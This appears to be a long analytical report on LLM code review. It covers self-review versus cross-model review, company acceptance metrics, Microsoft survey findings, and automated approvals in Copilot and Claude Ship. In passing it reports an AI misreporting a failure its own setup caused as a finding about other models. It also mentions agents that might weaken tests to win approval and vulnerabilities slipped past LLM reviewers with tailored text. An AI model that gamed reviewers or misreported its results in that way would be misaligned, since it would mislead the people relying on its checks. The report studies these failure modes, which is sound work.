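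A model can also base its conclusions on its own mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran for the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated the missing answers, which its own setup had caused, as a key finding about those models' abilities. A fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra might have read the results the same way.

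No experiment on code clearly isolates the effect of a model repeating, during review, the misunderstanding that caused the bug. Researchers would need to compare how often a model misses its own bugs with how often it misses equally difficult bugs by other models. They would also need to remove differences in style and start every review in a new session.

In a small test in August 2026, the blogger clementzach had two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, write solutions to about 400 short Python problems and review both their own and each other's. After adjusting for which model wrote the program and which reviewed it, the odds of catching a bug were about a third lower when a model reviewed its own code (95% confidence interval 14% to 46% lower).

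We would expect this if models repeat their own misunderstandings, but the test didn't strip out style, so a preference for familiar code could also contribute. The article is unclear about what share of bugs the reviewers caught, giving 12.1% in the text while its statistical model implies about 30%. Using a different reviewer didn't measurably change how many programs were wrong at the end, because review seldom made a broken program work.

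### Mixing models from different companies

Shakhabov (2026), in *Autonomous Code Review*, found that review by another model did not change how patches performed on tests that neither model could see. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each wrote patches for 12 past issues from five open-source repositories, and each reviewed the other's patches. The model that wrote a patch decided which criticisms to accept and could revise its work. Shakhabov ran the tests on each patch before and after this process.

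Of 48 planned runs, 40 finished. In those runs, the review didn't fix any failing patch or break any working one. Four patches passed both before and after review, and 36 failed both times.

Shakhabov warns against concluding that review is useless, and the experiment's design supports that caution. For nine of the 12 issues, the models received only the issue's title, and all 30 completed runs on those issues failed. Those titles may not have contained enough information to write the right patch or recognise a wrong one. That leaves ten completed runs on the other three issues, and four of those runs had already passed before review.

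The reviewer also had only one turn and no tools, and it saw only the diff. A correct comment could have left the result unchanged because the author model rejected it or because it concerned something the tests didn't cover. All 12 issues had appeared in earlier pilot runs, and the experiment included no comparison with human review. Even if the issues had been a random sample, review could change the result on about a fifth of issues overall and still have changed none of these 12.

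A larger experiment found that the result depends heavily on which model reviews which. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 116 programming-contest problems of medium or high difficulty. The reviewer saw the problem and the first model's program, couldn't run anything, and returned either the original or a corrected version. These are the shares of final programs that passed hidden tests:

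| | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Written by GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review of GPT-5.5's programs fixed 26 and broke 5. GPT-5.5 did nearly as well reviewing its own programs, fixing 21 and breaking 6, so most of the benefit didn't require a different model. Of the ten problems Claude had failed, GPT-5.5's review fixed three, and so did Claude's own. But GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's 106 working programs, so Claude with GPT-5.5 as reviewer did worse than Claude working alone.

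The stronger model's ability seems to matter more than using models from two companies. Claude writing code without review did slightly better than GPT-5.5 writing code with Claude reviewing it, and cost about half as much ($0.23 per problem compared with $0.44).

Some of the gains may come from solving the problem again rather than finding mistakes in the original program, because the reviewer returns a complete program. Contest problems also have precise specifications and fit in one file. The experiment is still a good reason to check how often a second model damages good code before adding it.

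A fair test of mixing models also needs a second review by the same model, because two runs of one model can differ. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) describes a trial in which OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus each found problems in a commit that the other missed. Each model reviewed the commit only once, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from using two models. One reviewer also had permission to run code and used nearly twice as many tokens as the other.

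*When Does a Second Model Help?* compares two reviews by the same model with one review each by two different models. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the 150 planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But that was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain could come from GPT-5.4 being better at the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, scored no higher than Claude did when Claude reviewed its own work. Claude in a new session did better than the other models on the code but worse on the documents.

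We can estimate the correlation between the reviewers' misses from the overlap in what they found. Two Claude reviews both found 52% of the errors that either one found. For Claude and GPT-5.4, the overlap was about 41%. If these figures describe the same pairs of reviews as the coverage figures, the correlation was about 0.5 for the two Claude reviews and 0.3 for the mixed pair. On the same assumption, a single GPT-5.4 review found nearly half of the errors and a single Claude review about a third. About two thirds of the mixed pair's extra coverage would then come from GPT-5.4's higher detection rate, and only a third from the two models missing different errors.

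### Which kind of second check is most independent

No experiment has directly compared a new session, a different model and a different kind of check on the same code. A new session should be the default for model review because it costs little and avoids the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found. But it is the least independent of the three, since the same model can still miss the same defects.

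A different model probably adds some independence, but less than you might expect from its separate name and maker. It is worth adding if it reviews the team's code well without rejecting too many sound changes. A weaker reviewer could miss different defects and still catch too few to be useful.

A different kind of check, such as testing, is likely to give the most independence. In Basili and Selby's experiment, people who read code and people who tested it caught different kinds of fault, even though both worked from the same specification. A test that attempts a purchase with an expired discount would expose the checkout bug whatever the reviewer concluded about the expiry code. But if the model that wrote the code also writes the tests, it may leave expiry out of both for the same reason.

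Misses also seem less correlated between human and model reviewers than between two reviews by the same model. On Yang and colleagues' 1,000 bugs, the correlation between people's misses and Claude Opus 5's works out at about 0.17, compared with roughly 0.5 for the two Claude reviews above. The tests used different models and defects, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

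## What records and surveys show about LLM reviewers at work

Companies that run an LLM reviewer on pull requests rarely know which defects the code contains, so they usually track how developers respond to the reviewer's comments.

### What companies measure

Google was early to give an LLM reviewer to a large workforce. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya et al., 2024) describes the tool, AutoCommenter, which checked whether changes in C++, Java, Python and Go followed good coding practice. That included rules that human reviewers had to check because conventional software couldn't. Vijayvergiya and colleagues concluded that AutoCommenter helped developers, but it concentrated on coding practices, so its success is poor evidence of how well an LLM finds functional defects.

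ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built a reviewer in which one model looks for breaches of a set of review rules and a second discards findings that seem wrong. In *BitsAI-CR* (2025), Sun, Xu and colleagues report that more than 12,000 people used it each week and that 75% of its comments were correct. Developers later changed the flagged lines after 26.7% of comments on code in Go, the company's main language. If both percentages describe the same comments, at least 48% of comments were correct but were not followed by a change to the flagged lines. Developers can also change a line for unrelated reasons, so the share of comments that persuaded them may be lower than 26.7%.

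*RovoDev Code Reviewer* reports Atlassian's year-long evaluation of its own LLM reviewer. About 39% of the tool's comments led to a change in the code. The evaluation covered more than 1,900 repositories, according to *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag. The article also reports that the median time to complete a pull request fell by 30.8% and that people wrote 35.6% fewer comments.

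Atlassian counts the drop in human comments as a saving, and it may well be one, since a colleague doesn't need to point out a missing check that the tool has already caught. But colleagues will also write fewer comments if they read less carefully because they assume the tool has dealt with the details. To distinguish these two explanations, Atlassian would need to know whether more bugs got through.

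A study at Beko, a maker of household appliances, found the opposite change in speed. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan and colleagues examined 4,335 pull requests from three projects, including 1,568 that an LLM tool had reviewed. Developers resolved 73.8% of the tool's comments, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, though the trend differed between projects. Neither company randomly assigned pull requests to automated review, so it may not have caused either change in speed.

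The analytics company Jellyfish reports unusually good results from Bugbot, an AI reviewer that its own engineers use. The same developers more than doubled their output, reviewers requested 39% fewer changes, and there were 20% fewer bugs per developer. But developers who used Bugbot also submitted pull requests that were 82% smaller than those of developers who didn't. If developers split the same work into smaller pieces, they would submit more pull requests, and each would probably need fewer corrections, regardless of what Bugbot found. The drop in bugs is more interesting because it concerns the code rather than the review comments, but it comes from a single team at a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams.

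### Accepted comments and missed defects

A high acceptance rate shows that developers found the tool's comments worth acting on, but it can't measure what the tool missed, because developers can only accept or reject comments it wrote.

In the checkout example, suppose an LLM reviewer makes one comment, asking the developer to rename "tmp2", and she does. The tool's acceptance rate is 100%, even though it missed the bug that lets customers use expired discounts.

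Acceptance rate can also rank tools in the wrong order. Suppose 100 changes contain 50 bugs. One tool writes ten comments, eight of which lead developers to fix a bug. Another writes 60 comments, 30 of which lead to a fix. The first has an acceptance rate of 80% and the second only 50%, but the first misses 42 bugs and the second misses 20. A team that hates noise might still choose the first tool, but it would give up 22 bug fixes to avoid 28 unhelpful comments.

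A company that tries to raise its acceptance rate may therefore make its reviewer more lenient. The easiest way to raise the rate is to post only the comments the model is most confident about, which raises the threshold for objecting. Developers will get fewer bad comments and like the tool better, but they won't see the correct objections that the filter removed.

Acceptance doesn't prove that a comment was right, either. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a developer interviewed at Microsoft described AI comments that looked plausible but made no sense, which led people to change the code and introduce problems. Each of those comments would count as a success in a company's records.

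The rate can also understate a tool's value. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that developers on public projects adopted suggestions from AI less often than suggestions from people, but that some of the rejected AI suggestions had identified a problem that developers then fixed in another way.

### How often developers act on a bot's comments

Developers seem to act on a smaller share of comments outside the companies that build these tools. Jellyfish's *The Real Impact of AI Code Review Agents* used LLMs to analyze the comments and later commits on 1,000 reviews by AI agents. People responded to 56% of the reviews, and only 18% of the reviews seemed to lead to a code change. The 18% isn't directly comparable with Atlassian's 39%, because Jellyfish counted whole reviews and Atlassian counted comments.

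Developers might have ignored many of these reviews because they were still trying out the tools. Only 8% of the companies that used review agents had settled on one or two products after testing several, and the average company used agents on just 22% of its reviews. A team that is still testing a tool may not have given it project-specific instructions, and its developers may not have decided whether the tool's comments are worth answering.

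In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), Sun, Kuang and colleagues examined more than 22,000 comments by 16 AI review tools in 178 public GitHub repositories. How often comments led to code changes varied widely between tools. Developers were more likely to change the code when a comment was short, when it included a piece of code, and when someone had requested the review rather than the tool starting it automatically.

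That last result is only an association. Developers who ask for a review presumably want one, and so are more likely to act on a comment than developers who get the same comment without asking. A company that switches from reviews on request to automatic reviews of every pull request may therefore see its acceptance rate drop even though the comments are as good as before.

### People who see a machine's comments first

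A bot usually finishes reviewing a pull request before a colleague opens it, so the colleague may read the code with the bot's comments already attached. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, tested how this affects reviewers. In theוstudy, 29 experts reviewed programs with or without an LLM's review to start from, and the researchers recorded more than 50 hours of their work.

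The experts agreed with most of the issues the LLM raised. But those who started from its review tended to look at the places it had flagged and searched less elsewhere. They reported more low-severity issues than experts working alone, and no more high-severity ones. They didn't finish faster or feel more confident in their reviews.

This result is discouraging for teams that expect a person to catch whatever the model misses. The formula for two reviewers in the previous section assumes a certain correlation between their misses, and showing one reviewer the other's comments could well raise that correlation. A person who would have examined the expiry code might instead spend the time deciding whether the LLM is right about "tmp2".

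An earlier experiment, *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini and colleagues, 2020), had more encouraging results. In it, 85 developers reviewed a change, and some of them could see a comment from another reviewer. When the comment was about a kind of bug that reviewers don't normally look for, people who saw it were more likely to find another bug of the same kind. A comment about a more familiar kind of bug had no such effect. The comments didn't make people less likely to find other kinds of bug.

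About 70% of the same developers had shown availability bias in a separate psychological test, meaning they gave too much weight to whatever came easily to mind. So they could be influenced, but an existing comment didn't measurably harm their reviews.

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. A single comment reminds a reviewer of something to look for, while a full review may suggest that somebody has already checked the whole change. The source could matter as well, since the comments shown to Spadini and colleagues' participants didn't come from a machine. An experiment would need to vary the extent of the review and its source separately to tell which explains the difference.

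Many developers at Microsoft use AI to guide their reviews, a practice that Tufano and colleagues' result should make them cautious about. Of the people Newman and colleagues surveyed, 57% had used AI comments on a pull request to understand it or decide where to look, and 79% had asked an AI themselves to help them understand a change or guide their review. However, when AI comments appeared, 89% had checked whether they were valid, and only 4% mostly ignored them.

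Checking an AI tool's comments protects against false objections, but not against defects the tool never mentioned. Developers seem to know this, since 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least that often that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Newman and colleagues collected useful remedies for most of the problems developers had with AI review, but none for overreliance.

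Authors can run the AI review and fix what it finds before asking a colleague to look. The colleague then reads a cleaner change and has fewer machine comments to follow. In the Microsoft survey, 69% had used this approach or seen others use it, and respondents ranked it as the most helpful strategy. In a survey on software releases by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 68% said that AI had influenced how they review. Of those, 86% used it to find problems before a person looked at the code, or about 58% of all respondents.

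It doesn't solve the whole problem, because the colleague may still assume that the AI has caught the bugs. Some of the Microsoft interviewees who trusted AI to remove low-level defects said they reviewed the design with less concern about the rest. Overall, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This division of work is sensible if the model is reliable on details, but even Claude Opus 5 missed more than a quarter of the known bugs in Yang and colleagues' collection, and a person thinking about the design may not catch those either.

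### AI review and the queue at Microsoft

Newman and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how AI review affects a large workforce. They first interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had very heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of the company's developers in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses.

Of the respondents, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a pull request and 82% had used AI for their own reviewing, most of them at least half the time. Most said AI had made their reviews better (78%, against 4% who said worse) and faster (68%, against 11% who said slower).

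Yet the people who used AI didn't find it easier to keep up. Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much respondents used AI for review or encountered its comments, and none was associated with less difficulty handling the volume of reviews, or with a smaller increase in difficulty since AI began writing code. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't (a correlation of 0.16).

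This is a correlation in a single survey, so it doesn't show that AI review fails to save time. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with long queues are more likely to start using AI. In that case, AI could help them a good deal and still leave them busier than colleagues who never needed it. The comparison also depends on the 18% who had never used AI for review, a small and probably unusual group in a company that encourages developers to experiment with it.

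Another explanation is that any time saved goes straight into reading more code. In the survey, 56% said keeping up had become harder since AI-assisted authoring and 22% said it had become easier. Pull requests had also changed:

| Since AI began helping authors write code | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
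| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The third row is the survey's closest measure of leniency. In it, 35% of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. One interviewee said that authors are in a rush and "want an approval, they don't want a review", and another said that many people "just rubber stamp" pull requests.

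Respondents could say both that AI had improved their reviews and that their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, because the questions compare different things. AI may help a reviewer with today's pull requests, but the reviewer may still be less careful than before AI made pull requests so large. The 78% who reported better reviews may also be wrong, just as the professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment were wrong about how many faults they had found.

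Interviewees also said they could no longer rely on an author's reputation. One used to review less rigorously when he knew a colleague wrote working code, but now had to review every change as closely as an intern's. The reviewers at Google who approved trusted colleagues' work more readily were taking a similar shortcut. If a colleague's name on a change no longer shows that they wrote the code or have read it, reviewers have good reason to object more readily, though they may not have time to do so.

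The study's interviews and survey gave partly different results. Interviewees complained that the same mistakes kept coming back and that authors ignored their comments, but survey respondents said both had become less common. Newman and colleagues interviewed mostly senior developers with the heaviest loads, which may explain the difference. The complaints therefore reflect the experience of the busiest reviewers better than that of the company as a whole.

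Only about 9% of the developers who received the survey gave usable answers, and people with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to reply. The survey also went only to people who had commented on a pull request in the previous six weeks. This excluded anyone who had approved changes in that time but never commented, so the survey probably missed some of the company's most lenient reviewers.

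### More code and more requests for changes

Company records do not depend on developers' impressions. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used Jellyfish's data on about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them.

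AI assistants, which suggest code as a developer types, had small effects, while coding agents had much larger ones. After firms adopted agents, their developers produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but the number of tasks they completed did not clearly increase. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

Review appears to have absorbed much of the difference. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report on the paper's review figures, and the AI-written Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) adds the starting point for requests for changes:

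| | After firms adopted coding agents |
|---|---|
| Time from submission to merge | up 49% |
| Comments per pull request | up 35% |
| Share of pull requests with changes requested | from 13% to about 25% |
| Share of workers who review code | up 14% |
| Size of pull requests | no significant change |

The 49% increase includes time that pull requests spent waiting, so it doesn't mean that people spent 49% longer reading each change. The extra rounds of revision are a more likely cause than the number of pull requests, because each round sends the change back to the author and then into the reviewer's queue again. There were 23% more pull requests but also 14% more people reviewing, so each reviewer had only about 8% more to review.

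Reviewers at these firms may have let more defects through as AI code increased, even though they requested changes to twice as large a share of pull requests as before. Suppose they stayed exactly as strict and skilled, flagging half of all defective changes and 5% of sound ones. If the share of defective changes rose from about 18% to 44%, their rate of requests would rise from 13% to 25%, and the defective changes they missed would rise from 9 in every 100 pull requests to 22.

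Those shares are invented, and the real cause may be partly different. Pipeline Mag reports that a junior engineer interviewed for the paper said that, after outages, his company began requiring a senior colleague to approve AI-generated code. If other firms did the same, some of the extra requests come from stricter reviewers rather than worse code, but the records can't show which ones.

Chen and Stratton's method gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than the correlations in the Microsoft survey, because it follows the same firms over time. It assumes that, without agents, firms that adopted early would have developed like those that adopted late or never. They argue that this is plausible because security and legal approval times vary between firms for reasons unrelated to growth. But if a firm changed its review rules when it brought in agents, the new rules could have caused the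 longer reviews, even if the assumption about growth held.

The study measures what happened when firms adopted agents that write code, but it doesn't estimate the effect of AI review, which was still marginal in these firms. By March 2026, nearly 80% of the firms used some form of AI review, but it took part in only 10.8% of pull requests and produced 23.3% of the comments that reviewers left. So where an AI reviewer was present, it wrote about twice as many comments as an average pull request received from all reviewers combined. That fits the complaints of the Microsoft developers, 53% of whom found AI comments too long or complicated at least half the time.

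These results will also need updating, because they come from Chen and Stratton's August version, whose data end before the current generation of coding agents. Woodruff (2026) notes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the pair released a new version on November 14, with 445 million events from 655 firms and data up to August 2026.

### Agents that review their own code

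*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a second LeadDev survey, in which 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review code that those agents had written. This is the least independent form of automated review. The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells a separate AI reviewer, sponsored the survey and would benefit if companies stopped letting agents review their own code.

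In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. At least 29% of respondents must therefore belong to both this group and the 47%, so the 47% doesn't mean that nearly half of companies merge code that only its own author has checked. The question behind the 47% also didn't distinguish between an agent that reviews its work in the same conversation and one that starts afresh, which made a large difference in Khullar and colleagues' experiments.

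It is less certain how much the manual review adds. Among respondents, 58% said that when they review AI-generated code, they understand its intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. The expired discounts in the checkout example would probably get past most of these reviewers, because the intent is clear, the tests pass and the problem is in another file.

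Like the Microsoft findings, these are self-reports from a group that may not represent the industry. Records of escaped defects would be better evidence, but only 22% of respondents said that their organisations track them. More (30%) said that their organisations track how many tokens their AI tools use, which they can use to work out what an LLM reviewer costs but not how many bugs it has missed.

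## Whether an automated approval can stand as a check on AI-written code

Since September 1, 2026, GitHub's Copilot has been able to submit an approval that counts towards the number required to merge, if an administrator allows it. The readiness assessment in every Copilot review still doesn't count. If only one approval is required, a team that turns this feature on can merge code that no person except its author has read. When the author is an AI agent, possibly no person has read it.

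### What Copilot and Claude can approve

GitHub lets repository administrators limit Copilot's approvals to certain file paths, so that Copilot could, for example, approve changes to documentation but not to payment code. If the author adds commits after Copilot has approved, GitHub withdraws the approval, as it would a person's. Otherwise an author could get a harmless change approved and then add a harmful one.

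Copilot can also run builds and tests while it reviews, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026). Reviews at the "Balanced" setting have used three models, plus another to combine their findings, since GitHub's November update, *Copilot code review* (2026). GitHub's August update, *Copilot code review* (2026), extended full reviews to pull requests from Copilot's own coding agent, so the same product can now write a change and review it. The announcement of approvals mentions no exception for such changes.

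GitHub announced the feature without giving a false approval rate. It does report that, at the "Lite" setting, having several agents review a change together raised the average number of comments developers addressed per review by 47% for high-severity findings and 11% for low-severity ones. Copilot probably finds more real problems as a result, but these figures don't measure how many defects it approves. Users can also report an assessment they disagree with, but they would have to notice a defect before they could report a mistaken approval.

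Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a similar product, Claude Ship, in beta on November 23. *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes three agents. Code Review looks for problems. PR Steward fixes them, along with failing tests and conflicts with other people's changes. Claude Approvals then applies a policy the team has written. Anthropic designed PR Steward not to approve or merge anything, and warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

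The policy is a file in the repository that sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the code and where Claude may approve. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that if several rules apply, the strictest one counts. A rule can depend on facts such as the number of changed lines, or on a classifier, meaning a model that assesses, for example, how risky the change is. Claude Approvals reads the policy from the repository's default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules for its own approval.

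Anthropic lists several ways a team could still remove human review without meaning to. The author can count as one of the required people, so a rule that requires one person doesn't guarantee that anybody else looks at the change. A rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a code review by itself, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. Such an approval means only that the change fits the policy, but GitHub can still count it as the one approval a merge gate requires.

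Anthropic's *Claude Ship* advises teams to start in observe mode, in which Claude posts its decisions but approves nothing, and to enforce the policy once those decisions match the ones their reviewers make. This works well for finding a badly written policy, but it doesn't test Claude's reviewing well. People approve most pull requests, so a tool that approves everything will usually agree with them, and every defect that both let through will count as agreement. A team would learn more by having Claude review old changes, including some that later proved defective, and counting how many defective changes it approves and how many sound ones it doesn't.

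Anthropic also cites the record of its Claude Code team, where Claude writes about 90% of the code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a process in which Claude reviews every pull request, a separate security review can block the merge, and a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve. The goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no increase in reverts (changes the team undoes) or incidents. From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%.

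This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI review. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes in total. The reverted share also leaves out defects that nobody noticed and those that the team fixed with a new change or avoided by switching a feature off. But the team also made mistakes easier to undo, which would tend to raise the reverted share, so the fall is hard to dismiss. At most, it shows that the whole process, including tests and gradual release, coped with a large increase in code.

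### Standards that require a second person

PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, requires them to review custom software for vulnerabilities before release. The review can be manual or automated. Under Requirement 6.2.3.1, manual reviewers must be people who know about code review and secure coding and did not write the code, and management must approve the change before release.

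A developer therefore can't be the only manual reviewer of her own code. But a company that uses an LLM reviewer could present it as automated review, without having to argue that the model is an "individual". The standard sets no detection rate for automated tools, so compliance wouldn't show that the reviewer catches many vulnerabilities.

The rule about authors is less clear for code from an agent. Suppose the developer at the online shop asks an agent to write the checkout change and then reads the result. If the agent is the author, she has reviewed code she did not write. If she is the author because she requested and submitted the change, a colleague still has to review it. The second interpretation fits the purpose of the rule better. A second reader is useful because they may not share the author's assumptions, and the developer may have put hers into the request.

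Under either interpretation, the record shows little about the quality of the review, because a colleague who barely looked at the change could leave the same record as one who spent an hour on it.

### The arguments over binding approvals

Supporters of automated approval can fairly ask critics to compare it with the human review that teams actually get. Most approvals in public repositories contain no words. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic says customers have told it that many pull requests are skimmed rather than read closely, though it was introducing a product to solve this problem. The amount of code is also growing beyond what people can read. Wang reports that changes per day in Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

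People also seem to approve too readily when a coding agent asks for permission to run a command. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users of Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, approved 97.1% of such requests in one week. *Approval is not oversight* (Unless, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89%. A fair comparison between the two would also need the share of safe commands that the automated check blocked. Permission requests interrupt a developer many times during a task, so people may well be more careful with a pull request.

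Another argument for automation is that a model can read every line of every change, however long the queue. GitHub used to limit Copilot's reviews to 300 files or 20,000 lines but removed that limit in August. Copilot still skips some files, which its overview now lists under "Files not reviewed", according to GitHub. A team can't support a claim of full coverage without checking that list.

A model's mistakes are also much easier to measure than a person's. A company can test a model on the same 200 old code changes every month, which few colleagues would agree to. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case for its reviewer and keeps a revision to the reviewer only if it raises the score. Such a test also needs code changes without defects, because otherwise a reviewer could raise its score just by objecting more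 often. Anthropic also uses developers' ratings of comments to tune its reviewer, but these ratings, like acceptance rates, don't count the defects it misses.

The threshold can be hard to adjust. When Kudum and colleagues told models how serious a false approval would be, some became more willing to approve. A team can still measure the error rates of different versions of its instructions and choose between them, and the argument holds if the team does this.

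Critics' most basic objection is that a model reviewing its own code may miss the same defects it missed when writing it. The blogger paddo checked this in his own logs, which included 51 reviews where another company's model examined changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the other model found a serious bug, such as a refund that the program counted twice. About a quarter of all findings by the other models were wrong.

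These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the bugs came from commits made after Claude's review. Claude also judged which findings were correct. More importantly, Claude didn't review the code a second time for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the bugs another look by the same model would have found.

Supporters of automated approval can answer that a team should use a different model for review, or add tests. This is good advice, but by giving it they accept that one approval from the model that wrote the code isn't enough.

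Another objection is that nobody can hold a model responsible. After an outage, someone has to explain the change, and a colleague who approved it has a reason to be more careful next time. The Claude Code team answers with a rule that Wang gives as "You land it, you own it". The rule ensures that somebody will deal with a fault, but it doesn't ensure that anybody will find it before the merge, because a developer who owns dozens of agent-written changes a day can't read them all closely. Supporters of automated approval could reply that a colleague who clicks "Approve" without reading adds no more protection.

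According to paddo, Anthropic's Claude Code team never counts an agent's approval as a person's, and always requires a person to approve changes to sensitive code such as billing.

Critics also argue that a model lacks information about what the team intended. A colleague might remember that the shop promised its suppliers that discounts would end exactly on time. An LLM reviewer can take this into account only if it is written somewhere the model can access. Supporters can reply that the team should document such requirements anyway, and that a human reviewer who is new to the code won't know them either. But people often don't realise they need to write a requirement down until they see a change that breaks it. A colleague who is unsure can also ask the author and read the answer, whereas Copilot can't see replies to its comments.

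The arguments for automation mostly show that a hurried human approval is a weak check. Teams therefore have good reason to add an LLM reviewer, but less reason to let its approval replace a person's where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Why code from an agent is harder to check

When a colleague submits a change, the reviewer can ask what she meant and consider her track record. The colleague also has her own reasons to get it right. If an agent wrote the change, the person who submits it may not be able to explain it. The agent may also have written the description and the tests, so a single misunderstanding can appear in all three and make them look consistent. Better agents may not make review easier, because their failures tend to be nearly right, and LLM judges accept more of them.

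Agents can also easily revise a change many times. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that on the Claude Code team, an agent has commonly fixed the problems reviewers found by the time the author returns. Anthropic's training course *AI in the PR review loop* describes a loop in which Claude deals with comments and failing checks until only the code owner's approval is missing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

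Most revisions that an agent makes after a rejection are probably improvements. But if the agent keeps revising until the reviewer approves, the process also selects for defects that the reviewer can't recognise. Suppose a reviewer who misses 40% of defects is given 100 defective changes. The reviewer approves 40 and rejects 60. If the agent repairs 30 of those 60 and alters the other 30 without removing the defect, the reviewer approves 12 of the 30 defective changes in the second round, and the agent tries again with the other 18.

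If m is the chance that the reviewer misses the defect in any round, and r is the chance that a rejection leads to a real repair, the share of defective changes that eventually merge with the defect is

m / [1 − (1 − m)(1 − r)]

With m at 0.4 and r at 0.5, the share is 57%, compared with the 40% that a single-round test would suggest. It falls to 43% if the agent repairs 90% of what the reviewer rejects, and rises to 87% if the agent repairs only 10%.

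The formula assumes that each round gives the reviewer a fresh chance to miss the defect. A model often gives the same verdict on the same code, which would lower these figures. But each revision changes the code, and the reviewer's comments show the agent exactly what drew the objection. Even an agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone may remove the only visible sign of a deeper fault if it responds to a comment about a confusing line by rewriting the line.

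paddo reports that Anthropic's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. In the example above, a three-round limit would lower the share of defective changes merged only from 57% to 56%, because the agent repairs half of those sent back and few are still under review after three rounds. A limit helps much more when the agent repairs nothing. All the defective changes would then eventually be merged without a limit, compared with 78% under a three-round limit.

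If an agent gets a change approved by weakening a test, other agents that see this might copy it. Preventing agents from changing the tests would be safer.

Deliberate manipulation is a further risk, since researchers have got known vulnerabilities past LLM reviewers with tailored text.

### The cost of a false approval in four roles

How much harm a false approval does depends on what happens next. An LLM reviewer can serve as an adviser, commenting on a change while a person reads it and decides whether to approve it. It can also serve as a filter that must approve a change before a person looks at it. In both roles, a person can still catch what the LLM missed. If the LLM is the sole approver, whether for low-risk changes or for all of them, only tests and other automatic checks can stop the defect from reaching users.

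A made-up example gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose a team has 1,000 changes, 50 of them defective, and that a person and an LLM reviewer each miss 40% of the defective ones. Let the correlation between their misses be 0.17, as in Yang and colleagues' collection. The team classes 600 changes as low-risk, and these include 20 of the 50 defective ones. Assume also that authors properly repair everything that either reviewer flags:

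| | Changes a person reads | Low-risk defective changes merged | Other defective changes merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1,000 | 8 | 12 |
| LLM as adviser or filter | 1,000 | 4 | 6 |
| LLM as sole approver for low-risk changes | 400 | 8 | 6 |
| LLM as sole approver for all changes | 0 | 8 | 12 |

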